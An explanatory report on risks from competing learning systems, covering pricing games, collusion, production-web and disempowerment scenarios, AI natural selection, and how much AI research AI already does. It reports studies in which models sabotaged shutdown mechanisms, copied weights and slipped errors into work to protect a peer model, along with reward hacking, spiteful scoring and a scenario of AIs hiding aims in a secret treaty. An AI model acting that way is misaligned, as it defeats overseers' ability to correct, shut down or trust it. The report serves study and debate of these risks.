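# Safety risks from learning systems that compete and interact

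## What does it mean for learning systems to compete?

A learning system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data or feedback rather than from hand-written rules. Learning systems now trade shares, set prices, bid for advertising space and write software, and the other party is often a learning system too. They compete when one system's success depends on what another does and their objectives do not fully coincide. Most of the vocabulary comes from two older fields: game theory, which is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, and multi-agent reinforcement learning, which studies several programs that learn by trial and error in a shared environment.

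### Two shops

For example, two coffee shops on the same street, North and South, might each let a program set their prices. Every morning, each program picks a whole-dollar price for a bag of beans that costs the shop $4. A hundred customers come by each day, and none will pay more than $10. They split evenly if the prices match; otherwise, ninety go to the cheaper shop and ten go to the more expensive one out of habit.

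*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the standard terms for the parts of such a system. Each program is an agent. It observes the state of its environment (say, yesterday's two prices), takes an action (today's price) and receives a reward, a number that scores the result (today's profit). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. The policy gives either one fixed action or a probability for each possible action. A learning algorithm then revises the policy based on the reward. North's program tries prices without being told which are good, and becomes more likely to choose those that score well.

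In current discussions of AI, "agent" usually means a system that pursues a task over many steps with little supervision. Most such agents run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. The same terms apply to these agents. The state is the text in front of the model, the actions are the words it writes and the commands it runs, and the policy is encoded in billions of numerical weights. Developers mostly adjust the weights during training, but an agent's behaviour can change faster than that. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that models also adapt to whatever they have just read, and that developers can rewrite an agent's instructions and recombine its software almost at will.

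### A moving target

Suppose South's program always charges $10. North then has an ordinary learning problem. It earns 50 × $6 = $300 a day if it charges $10, 90 × $5 = $450 if it charges $9, and $360 if it charges $8. With enough trials, North settles on $9, which remains the best price as long as conditions on the street stay the same.

Now South starts learning too. At $10, it has ten customers and earns $60 a day. It tries $8 and earns $360, while North's earnings at $9 fall from $450 to $50 that day. North's best price has become one of its worst, even though the customers and the costs haven't changed.

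North's program takes a while to catch up. A common learning rule keeps an estimate *Q* of what each price is worth and nudges it after every trial:

*Q* ← *Q* + *α*(*r* − *Q*)

The reward just received is *r*, and the learning rate, *α*, sets how far each update moves the estimate. With *α* = 0.1, the estimate for $9 falls from $450 to $410, then $374, then $342. It takes three days to drop below the $360 estimate for $8, which is also out of date, because charging $8 now yields $200 with South also at $8. North's best reply would be $7, which yields $270, but South may have changed its price again by the time North finds it. Designers often shrink *α* over time so that the estimates can settle. This works well in a fixed environment, but it makes a program less and less able to follow a rival that keeps learning.

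Researchers call this the moving target problem, or non-stationarity. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors, where paper is the perfect reply to a player who always plays rock, until that player learns to play something else. According to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), most theoretical results about a single learner no longer hold when several learn at the same time. For example, Hammond and colleagues note that Q-learning, which the rule above simplifies, is certain under modest conditions to reach the best policy when one agent learns alone, but can cycle without ever settling when there are several agents.

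When programs learn at the same time, one can also mistake the effects of another's actions for the effects of its own. If South happens to raise its price on the day North tries a new one, North's profit jumps and its program attributes the gain to its own new price. The same error happens in teams. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe two agents that gather resources for a joint score. One walks away from a resource just as the other picks one up, the score rises, and the first agent learns to walk away.

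Developers can benefit from an opponent that keeps changing. In self-play, they train a system against copies or earlier versions of itself, so the opponent gets harder to beat as the system improves.

### Equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

The best reply to any price from $10 down to $7 is to undercut it by $1, so the shops keep undercutting each other until both charge $6. Dropping to $5 would then earn a shop 90 × $1 = $90, while staying at $6 earns 50 × $2 = $100, so neither gains by changing its price alone. This is an equilibrium, meaning a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the agents, since each shop makes $100 here, compared with $300 when both charged $10. Programs that learn are also not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

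Cut the choice down to two prices, $10 and $8, and the tension is easier to see.

| | South charges $10 | South charges $8 |
|---|---|---|
| **North charges $10** | North $300, South $300 | North $60, South $360 |
| **North charges $8** | North $360, South $60 | North $200, South $200 |

If South charges $10, North earns more by charging $8 ($360) than $10 ($300). If South charges $8, North still earns more by charging $8 ($200) than $10 ($60). The same is true for South, so both charge $8 and make $200 each, although each would make $300 if they both charged $10. Game theorists call any game with this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Holding the high price is "cooperating" and undercutting is "defecting". Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse than if they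 had both cooperated.

Repetition changes the sums. Suppose both programs follow the policy "charge $10 until the other shop undercuts, then charge $8 for ever". Undercutting now brings in $60 extra today and costs $100 on every later day. If a program values tomorrow's dollar at a fraction *γ* of today's, holding the high price pays when

100*γ* / (1 − *γ*) ≥ 60, that is, when *γ* ≥ 0.375.

High prices are not an equilibrium when two pricing programs compete for a single day, but they can be one when the game is repeated and both programs give enough weight to future profit. In this game, weighting tomorrow's profit at even half of today's is enough. The programs don't have to send each other messages.

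### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

The owners choose which game their programs play, because they choose the reward. If one person owns both shops and rewards each program with the combined profit, the programs' interests are shared. Both do best when both shops charge $10, and neither gains by undercutting the other. If the reward is the number of customers, their interests are opposed, because the total is always 100 and one shop's gain is the other's loss. If each program is rewarded with its own shop's profit, their interests are mixed, because both gain from high prices but each also gains by undercutting the other.

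Hammond and colleagues define shared objectives strictly. Two agents that both want a prize only one can win have symmetrical objectives, but not the same objective. They argue that nearly all real interactions combine shared and conflicting interests. They distinguish three ways a group of AI systems can fail, based on the agents' interests and what people intend the group to do.

**Miscoordination** is failure among agents with the same objective. In one experiment, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, which tell cars to pull right for an ambulance, and another on rules for India, which tell them to pull left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations. The specialised pair failed in 31, because their rules were each good on their own but incompatible.

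**Conflict**, in the broad sense, is any outcome among agents with mixed interests that could be made better for someone without being worse for anyone else. Examples include war and an AI assistant booking a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Another example comes from GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the fifteen models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54% of runs.

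**Collusion** is cooperation that people did not want, such as two shops both keeping their price at $10 while customers pay more than they would if the shops competed. The owners don't have to tell their pricing programs to collude, because a program can learn by trial and error that high prices are profitable, as some have in experiments.

Whether an outcome counts as a failure depends as much on what people want from the group as on the agents' interests. When the shops' prices drift down to $8, the owners see a failure to cooperate, but the customers see a market working as it should. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse as the systems become more capable, because in those cases the agents' own objectives differ from what people want.

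*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* lists seven factors that can bring about these failures: information asymmetries (one agent knows what another does not), network effects (a small change in who is connected to whom alters the whole group), selection pressures (variants spread if they score well or attract users, whatever else they do), destabilising dynamics (agents adapt to one another in runaway loops), trouble with commitment and trust, emergent agency (a group shows abilities or goals that no member has) and multi-agent security (many agents open new routes of attack). The report does not claim that the list is complete or that its items never overlap. Some of the list was speculative in February 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summary from that month, *New Report*, acknowledged that most of these dynamics had yet to appear, and the full report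 gives no case of harmful emergent agency among advanced agents.

### Goals that nobody set

So far each program has done what its owner asked, but a program can also have a non-standard goal, which is an aim that departs from what the developer and the user wanted. Hammond and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. This report uses "goal" in the same sense, which need not imply an inner wish.

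A learner with a *relative goal* tries to beat its rival, even if that leaves it worse off. Suppose both shops are back at $6, earning $100 each, but North's training has left it pursuing the largest lead over South. North will now charge $5, which lowers its own profit to $90 but South's to $20. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) looked for this sort of spite in eight language models. Each model chose among four ways to allot points to itself and a peer. It could revise its choice after hearing whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing what the peer had supposedly picked. In one exchange, Qwen-3-30B gave up four points of its own to lower the peer's score, while Mistral-Small cooperated throughout. This is thin evidence for a lasting trait, since the prompts drew attention to who was winning, but it shows how little prompting the behaviour can need.

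A system with a *proxy goal* raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. For example, a pricing program rewarded for the number of bags sold will sell below cost. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harmless real case. OpenAI had built an automatic scorer to give its models a "nerdy" personality, but the scorer favoured answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, and the mentions became more common as OpenAI trained newer models on those answers.

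A *group goal* is to help other AI systems at the user's expense. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026) told eight leading models that another model existed and how it had behaved in the past, but didn't instruct them to protect it. All eight still acted to prevent its shutdown, at rates of up to 99%, using methods such as slipping errors into their work, disabling shutdown mechanisms and copying model weights elsewhere. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, stresses in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the models learned of their relationship with the other model from documents they found during a task.

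The last kind is a *survival goal*, which is a goal to keep running or to spread. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction to leave the mechanism alone. How much of this behaviour reflects a survival goal is open to dispute, because the models were finishing a job and their behaviour varied with the wording and placement of the instruction. Fortune reports a Google DeepMind study that traced earlier cases of models resisting shutdown largely to prompts that stressed how much the task mattered. Whatever the cause, a person trying to switch the system off has the same problem, though the remedy may differ.

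### Two contests

"AI competition" can mean two things, which people often confuse. In the first, companies and governments race to build better AI. People decide to build a larger data centre, set an earlier release date or shorten a safety test, and AI is the product. In the second, AI systems themselves compete by setting prices, placing bids, probing a rival's defences or choosing the next experiment. On the coffee street, the owners are in the first kind of competition when they shop for better pricing software, and the software is in the second when it sets prices.

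Most writing on AI races is about the developers. Hammond and colleagues observe that even work that treats AI risk in terms of evolution and selection has mostly applied the idea to firms and states. But competition between people and competition between AI agents reinforce each other. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that adapt and act on their own to outcompete agents that wait for human approval. A shop owner who checks every price would then lose customers to one who does not, so competition between people leads them to hand decisions to machines.

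The remedies differ, however, because a pact among developers to slow down would leave the agents already in use free to undercut one another. Making each agent faithful to its own user would not stop conflict either, because two faithful agents will still clash if their users' interests do.

When a program makes a competitive move, the aim behind it may come from the program's owner or from training. If South's owner tells the program to undercut North, the owner has chosen to compete with North and the program chooses only the price. If the owner asks only for profit and the program discovers undercutting, the owner chose the aim but not the tactic. But if the owner asked for profit and training produced a program that charges $5 because that price hurts North, no person chose the aim or the tactic.

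## How could AI systems, rather than their developers, come to drive technological competition?

People still make the large decisions in the race to build better AI. AI systems would be driving that race if their choices determined which technologies come next and people could no longer change much by deciding otherwise. Several writers have forecast this since 2016, and all of them expect firms to hand decisions to machines because their rivals do. Critics mostly accept that step but dispute what follows from it.

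### An economy with nobody at the end of it

*Ascended Economy?* (2016), a Slate Star Codex blog post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to improve the world, the workers want wages, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother who buys one of the cars wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software. Each replacement raises profit, so a company run for profit makes all of them. Next an automated fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies, so the economy keeps growing but hardly any of the growth benefits people.

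This requires an economy that can run without human customers, and Alexander has doubts about that. He imagines one firm that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel, each buying from the other forever. But someone has to start such a loop, and nobody wants one. The earliest companies must sell to people, later companies sell to those companies, and so on, which should tie the whole chain to human demand.

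Alexander thought the chain of suppliers could stop serving human wants by accident. Two pricing programs once pushed the price of a book on fly genetics above $20 million, and a long chain could drift less visibly if each layer served the next slightly badly. In a hypothetical chain of a hundred layers, if each kept 99% of what its customer wanted, only 37% would remain at the far end. Still, Alexander did not expect this future, because he thought superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would probably emerge in a laboratory before anyone could build an economy around it.

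### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes how the automated economy could arise without an accident. In his story, technology companies sell software that helps managers run a business, and managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because they negotiate and deliver faster, and one of them adapts the software to do engineering, including upgrading the management software.

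Critch calls the resulting network a "production web". Its companies roughly maximise production, though their actual goals are whatever their software acquired in training. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so harm is hard to prove in court, and regulators can't follow the transactions. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

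Critch then retells the story with the engineers losing their jobs before the managers. In another version, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and stricter countries give way. All three versions end the same way. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure, which rewards fast production over slow production, whoever carries out each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to hold one person back. Similarly, shutting down one AI system or one company leaves the pressure in place for another to respond to. He therefore wants people to reduce the pressure itself, as well as improve the aims of individual systems.

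In a faster version of the story, automated organisations broker deals between companies and take a cut. They buy computing power to test better ways of bargaining, and many start their own AI research programmes to gain leverage. The AI systems then drive technological competition, because no developer sets the research agenda.

The stories assume that firms adopt the most efficient method soon after it appears. One admiring reviewer of Critch's post objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers can push back.

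### Why would a firm drop human review?

In a variation on the earlier example of two coffee shops, North and South, each owner still approves every price the shop's program proposes. The shops share $400 a day in profit, which they split evenly if both owners approve prices or neither does. Approving prices takes up time worth $40 a day to each owner. A shop that stops doing this reacts faster and takes $100 a day from a rival that still reviews prices. It also makes mistakes that nobody catches, which cost it an average of $80 a day.

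| | South keeps review | South drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **North keeps review** | North $160, South $160 | North $60, South $220 |
| **North drops review** | North $220, South $60 | North $120, South $120 |

North earns $60 more by dropping human review, whatever South does. The same is true for South, so both drop it and earn $120 each instead of the $160 they would earn if both kept it. This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which keeping review is the cooperative move.

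The outcome depends on three amounts: the cost of review (*c*), the profit that a faster shop takes from a slower one (*g*), and the losses from mistakes that review would have caught (*L*). A shop gains by dropping review when *L* < *c* + *g*, but if both drop it, both are worse off when *L* > *c*. With the numbers above, the dilemma exists when losses are between $40 and $140 a day. Below that range, the shops are right to save the money, and above it, each shop keeps its reviewer whatever the other does.

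*L* covers only what the shop pays. If the mistakes also cost customers $500 a day, the shop still drops review, but it would keep review if a law made it pay a little over $60 of that. The owners also have to estimate *L*, and a rare disaster may never have appeared in their records. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety predicts that overseers will check AI output carefully at first, then stop after months or years in which they had nothing to correct. A year without corrections is good evidence that ordinary mistakes are rare, but poor evidence about a failure that happens once in twenty years.

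Shops that compete repeatedly can sustain human review, just as they can sustain high prices. Suppose each shop keeps its reviewer until the other drops theirs. A shop that drops review then gains an extra $60 today but loses $40 on every later day, so both shops keep it if they value a dollar tomorrow at 60 cents or more today. Prices are public, but North can't easily tell whether South's owner still reads the proposals or just clicks "approve", so an agreement to keep human review would need inspections.

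### Handing over more than prices

A shop owner who regrets delegating can start approving prices again, but the darker forecasts assume that larger handovers are hard to undo. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case for this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose influence even if no AI system plots against them. In their account, economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, those institutions can prosper while treating people badly, and people have less to withhold in protest. The effects can also spread from the economy to government, for example when automated firms spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them.

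The premise that institutions neglect people they don't need is doubtful. Rich countries pay pensions to millions of people who have stopped working, which counts against a simple version of it. But pensioners still have influence because they vote, and Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose influence too as governments depend less on their citizens.

*AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes AI systems with aims of their own. In the worse of its two endings, the American and Chinese governments let their most advanced systems manage an arms build-up and negotiate its end. The systems publicly design a joint successor that is supposed to keep the peace. But neither system shares its government's aims, and they actually design the successor to guarantee both of them a share of future resources. For this to work, each system must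 have stable aims, hide them, and trust the other to keep the deal, and both governments must fail to notice the successor's real purpose.

In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry rejects the idea that AI systems have such aims, arguing that people mistake the narrow targets of software for the drives of an evolved animal. He cites the engineer Eric Drexler's observation that an AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a short task and then vanish, with no lasting entity behind them. The organisation behind *AI 2027* has answered a similar criticism of a later scenario by pointing out that staff at the leading laboratories talk about AI motivations all the time, because it helps them predict what models do. That justifies ascribing goals to a model during a task, but the secret treaty would require the same goal to persist across many copies and many months.

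A 2026 blog post extends delegation to the choice of what to build. It assumes that developers race about as hard as they can, though it notes that competition is rarely total. Such developers would let AI systems choose which research to do, which new systems to design and which strangers' systems to trust. They would do so without being able to check the choices, because a developer who waited to understand them would lose time. The post predicts that the AI systems would then move away from today's large, centrally trained models towards many specialised ones that learn from local data. The result would be a fast-growing variety of artificial life-forms that could not be controlled from any single place. This is the most direct answer to how AI systems could come to drive technological competition, but also the most speculative, since it depends on specialised designs beating the large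 general models that lead today.

### Would an aligned firm turn on its owners?

An AI system is "aligned" with its owner if it pursues what the owner wants. In the comments on Critch's post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked where an aligned, fully automated firm would act against its shareholders. Such a firm would automate, trade and invest as quickly as any other. But if water ran short, it would work as hard to secure water for its owners as to build factories. If it saw disaster coming, it would tell the board. Christiano argued that competition explains why firms produce a lot, but not why the proceeds stop reaching people. If the software was misaligned all along, the remedy is to align each system better with its owner.

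Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. At first the program that runs the company meets the board regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the program to act without meeting first. The program may warn the directors that it will follow their wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because other boards have already done the same. Every board wishes the others would stop. This is the delegation game again, except that the owners give up influence over the company's direction.

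Christiano sees a program that drifts away from its owners' wishes when nobody is checking as a textbook case of misalignment. I think most readers would agree that the word fits, but Critch has still given a reason why boards might knowingly use such a program.

Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much caring about people puts a firm at a disadvantage. Christiano imagined an investor who saves 95% of income and spends the rest on human needs, in an economy where the average saving rate is 99%. He estimated that the investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third. Either way the decline is slow, and a small share of so large an economy would keep everyone comfortable. Critch agreed about the long run but worried about the early period, when a faction that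 cares only about growth speeds up its own country or company, and rivals copy the faction instead of bargaining to restrain it. Christiano did not see why that faction would pull ahead of people who care about human welfare and also invest.

Another commenter observed that a handful of governments control most of the world's wealth and force. If their AI advisers honestly told them that unchecked competition would kill them, these governments would have the motive and the means to stop it. This is a strong objection to the production web scenario, but it assumes that the advisers can foresee the disaster as well as report it honestly. In 2021, Critch put the chance of human extinction this century through a race of this kind at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single system. He based these figures on his own judgement, not on a model.

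### Natural selection among programs

Owners may want aligned systems and still end up with others, if the others spread faster. Hendrycks bases his forecast on this possibility. Natural selection doesn't require genes. It requires the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out:

- **Variation:** individuals differ from one another.
- **Retention:** later individuals resemble earlier ones.
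- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, because firms adapt them to different jobs, build new versions from old ones, and copy whatever works. Hendrycks adds the premise that selection tends to favour selfishness, meaning behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, with or without conscious intent. One of his examples compares an agent instructed "don't break the law" with one instructed "don't get caught breaking the law". The second agent can do everything the first can, and occasionally something more profitable, so firms that look only at results will prefer it.

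Suppose that 1% of the agents in use are of the unscrupulous kind, and that their numbers grow 10% faster per round than the rest. A round is the time it takes firms to compare results and decide which agents to copy. If *p* is the unscrupulous agents' share after *n* rounds, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (0.01 / 0.99) × 1.1ⁿ

They reach half of the population when 1.1ⁿ = 99, which takes about 48 rounds. Their share is 9% after 24 rounds and 99% after 96. The first 48 rounds take nearly half a century if firms choose new agents once a year, but eleven months if they choose every week. Hendrycks therefore cares about the number of generations, not years.

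He also cites the Price equation, which biologists use to track any trait in any population:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how strongly a system shows the trait, such as a readiness to deceive, and *w* is how many successors it leaves. A bar or E marks an average over the population. The covariance term is positive when more deceptive systems leave more successors. The last term covers changes between a system and its successors (Δ*z*), including any retraining. Developers can therefore work against a trait by refusing to copy the systems that have it, or by training it out of the next version. The equation holds whatever developers do, so it does not imply that selfish AI will win. The outcome depends on the values of the two terms.

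### Wolves or dogs?

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many gentle and obedient dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection in the wild. AI development also differs from wild evolution because engineers make large, planned changes, features pass between unrelated systems, and companies decide what to release. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since people breed fighting dogs and an army could breed lethal software. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they went feral, copying themselves without human supervision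 and competing for computing power and money.

In the worked example, firms can more than cancel the unscrupulous agents' 10% advantage if they find and remove more than one in eleven of them each round. If they remove 12% each round, the unscrupulous share shrinks from 1% to about 0.2% over 48 rounds. Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on whether the people selecting agents can recognise the bad trait and want to remove it. A firm that profits from an agent's undetected lawbreaking may make little effort to find it.

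Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), make nearly the same distinction, between "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, where they don't. But they think breeding offers much less protection than Boudry and Friederich suppose. Farmers select for traits like milk yield or the size of a corn stalk, which have little effect on how easily they can control the animal or plant, but developers select for intelligence, the advantage that lets people control animals. *Evolvable AI* also warns that incomplete control selects for resistance, as antibiotics do in bacteria. In the worked example, if firms catch a new variant only 5% of the time, its numbers still grow 4.5% faster per round than those of the honest agents, and it goes from 1% to half of the population in about 104 rounds.

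Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that developers have made chess programs stronger for decades without making them harder to control. This comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, whereas an agent with a command line can edit the script meant to shut it down, as several models did in the shutdown experiments of Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish. His answer on decentralised development is better. Müller and colleagues point out that thousands of people now copy and modify openly released models, and he replies that thousands of people also bred medieval dogs and crops. Like those breeders, the people modifying models still choose which traits to keep, and their different tastes may pull AI in many directions instead of towards a single selfish type. He also argues that deception is a disadvantage because laboratories retrain models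 to remove it, but this holds only for the deception they detect.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry continued the argument in *Reply to Boudry*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. They stressed that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and that no practical amount of testing rules out a rare catastrophic failure. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or broke into other machines to do so. They acknowledged that evolution did not produce this ability, but it removes one of the barriers between evolution under human control and evolution outside it.

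Boudry responded that breeders have always judged by appearances, and did well for thousands of years without knowing genetics. He expects feral AI to resemble computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without bringing down civilisation, and he adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. For defence, he relies on docile AI systems to hunt down the feral ones. The defenders would have to be willing to shut down other AI systems, but in the peer-preservation experiments all eight models acted to prevent such shutdowns.

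Despite their disagreements, the two sides want much the same rule. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, which publicised the original paper, reports that its authors want "absolute and complete" central human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

### Which premises can be tested?

Some of these disagreements are about what words mean, so no experiment will settle them. Examples are whether breeding counts as natural selection, and whether a program that drifts because its board stopped checking it is "misaligned" or just less aligned than before. Other premises are empirical, even if nobody has yet collected the evidence.

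| Premise | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| Firms gain by dropping human review | Speed, profits and losses at similar firms with and without it |
| Firms can't easily restore review | What happens to firms and agencies that try |
| AI systems choose what to build next | Who sets the research agenda, and how often people overrule the AI |
| An AI system keeps the same aims over time | Its behaviour across unrelated tasks, copies and months |
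| Harmful traits spread faster than developers remove them | How common a trait is in successive versions, including among users' modified copies |
| AI systems can evolve outside human control | Unsupervised copying in which changes pass to later copies and affect which of them survive |

The last row needs more than a demonstration of self-copying, because a program that makes perfect copies of itself can be a serious nuisance but gives selection no variation to work on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators add an "evolvability risk assessment" to their existing checks. It would examine the whole system around a model, because a model that cannot change by itself may still be part of a setup that copies, modifies and selects agents. They argue that without measurable thresholds, regulators have no reproducible way to tell when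 a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls on its replication.

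## How much AI research do AI systems already do, and could it feed on itself?

The forecasts of machine-driven competition depend on AI systems that can do AI research. In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and judge the experiments that lead to better AI. If the better AI then does better research, the process could feed on itself, which is called recursive self-improvement. AI systems already do a large share of the work in the leading laboratories, but they do much more of the coding and testing than of the decision-making.

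### How long a task can AI finish?

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can finish. It pays skilled people to do self-contained jobs in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt the same jobs, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form, the chance of success on a job that takes a person time *t* is

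*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If *β* is 1, an agent with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds at least 80% of the time only on tasks shorter than about 7 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures difficulty, and that agents usually finish much faster than people do. The people used for comparison are new to the job and take longer than someone who already knows the code.

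In March 2025, the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found horizons of up to 27 hours among public models. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The scale is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that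 the step from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Choosing the next experiment

Research also takes judgement about which experiments are worth running. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this separately from coding skill, using eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing the data to train a language model on. The model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second AI agent, the same in every run, writes the code and runs it on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time.

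Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many from leading laboratories, who worked under the same conditions and without AI advice. A model that matches the best human score on a task in half the chip time has a "compute multiplier" of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would need about 17 hours of chip time where the best expert needed 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' runs cost $9,123.

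The leading models are getting to a good answer much sooner. Their multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of chip time, has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

The tasks also overstate the models' ability by giving them a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and ignored gains smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

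None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component. The human experts didn't invent one either, so the result doesn't clearly show a limit on AI research. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to do more than combine and adapt known methods.

### Inside the laboratories

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. This is weak evidence about the speed of research, because when coding gets faster, researchers spend their time on whatever is still slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human research work, up from less than one before June. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day. OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled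 researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

Hours of running time don't show how much the agents achieve. *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (The Rundown AI, 2026) states that, according to OpenAI's November report, agents finished 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

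These rates are well below what METR's chart would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. For the same models, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure, which his numbers put at about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because requests inside the companies can be vague, depend on knowledge the agent lacks, or be impossible to fulfill. But a laboratory's research consists of such requests, so Naam is right that the length of tidy tasks that models can complete is weak evidence of how much of a researcher's job AI can take over.

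Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap when it gave six models tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee on any task. In hand-graded scores, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters especially for self-improvement, because a system that judges its own research this way would keep the wrong results.

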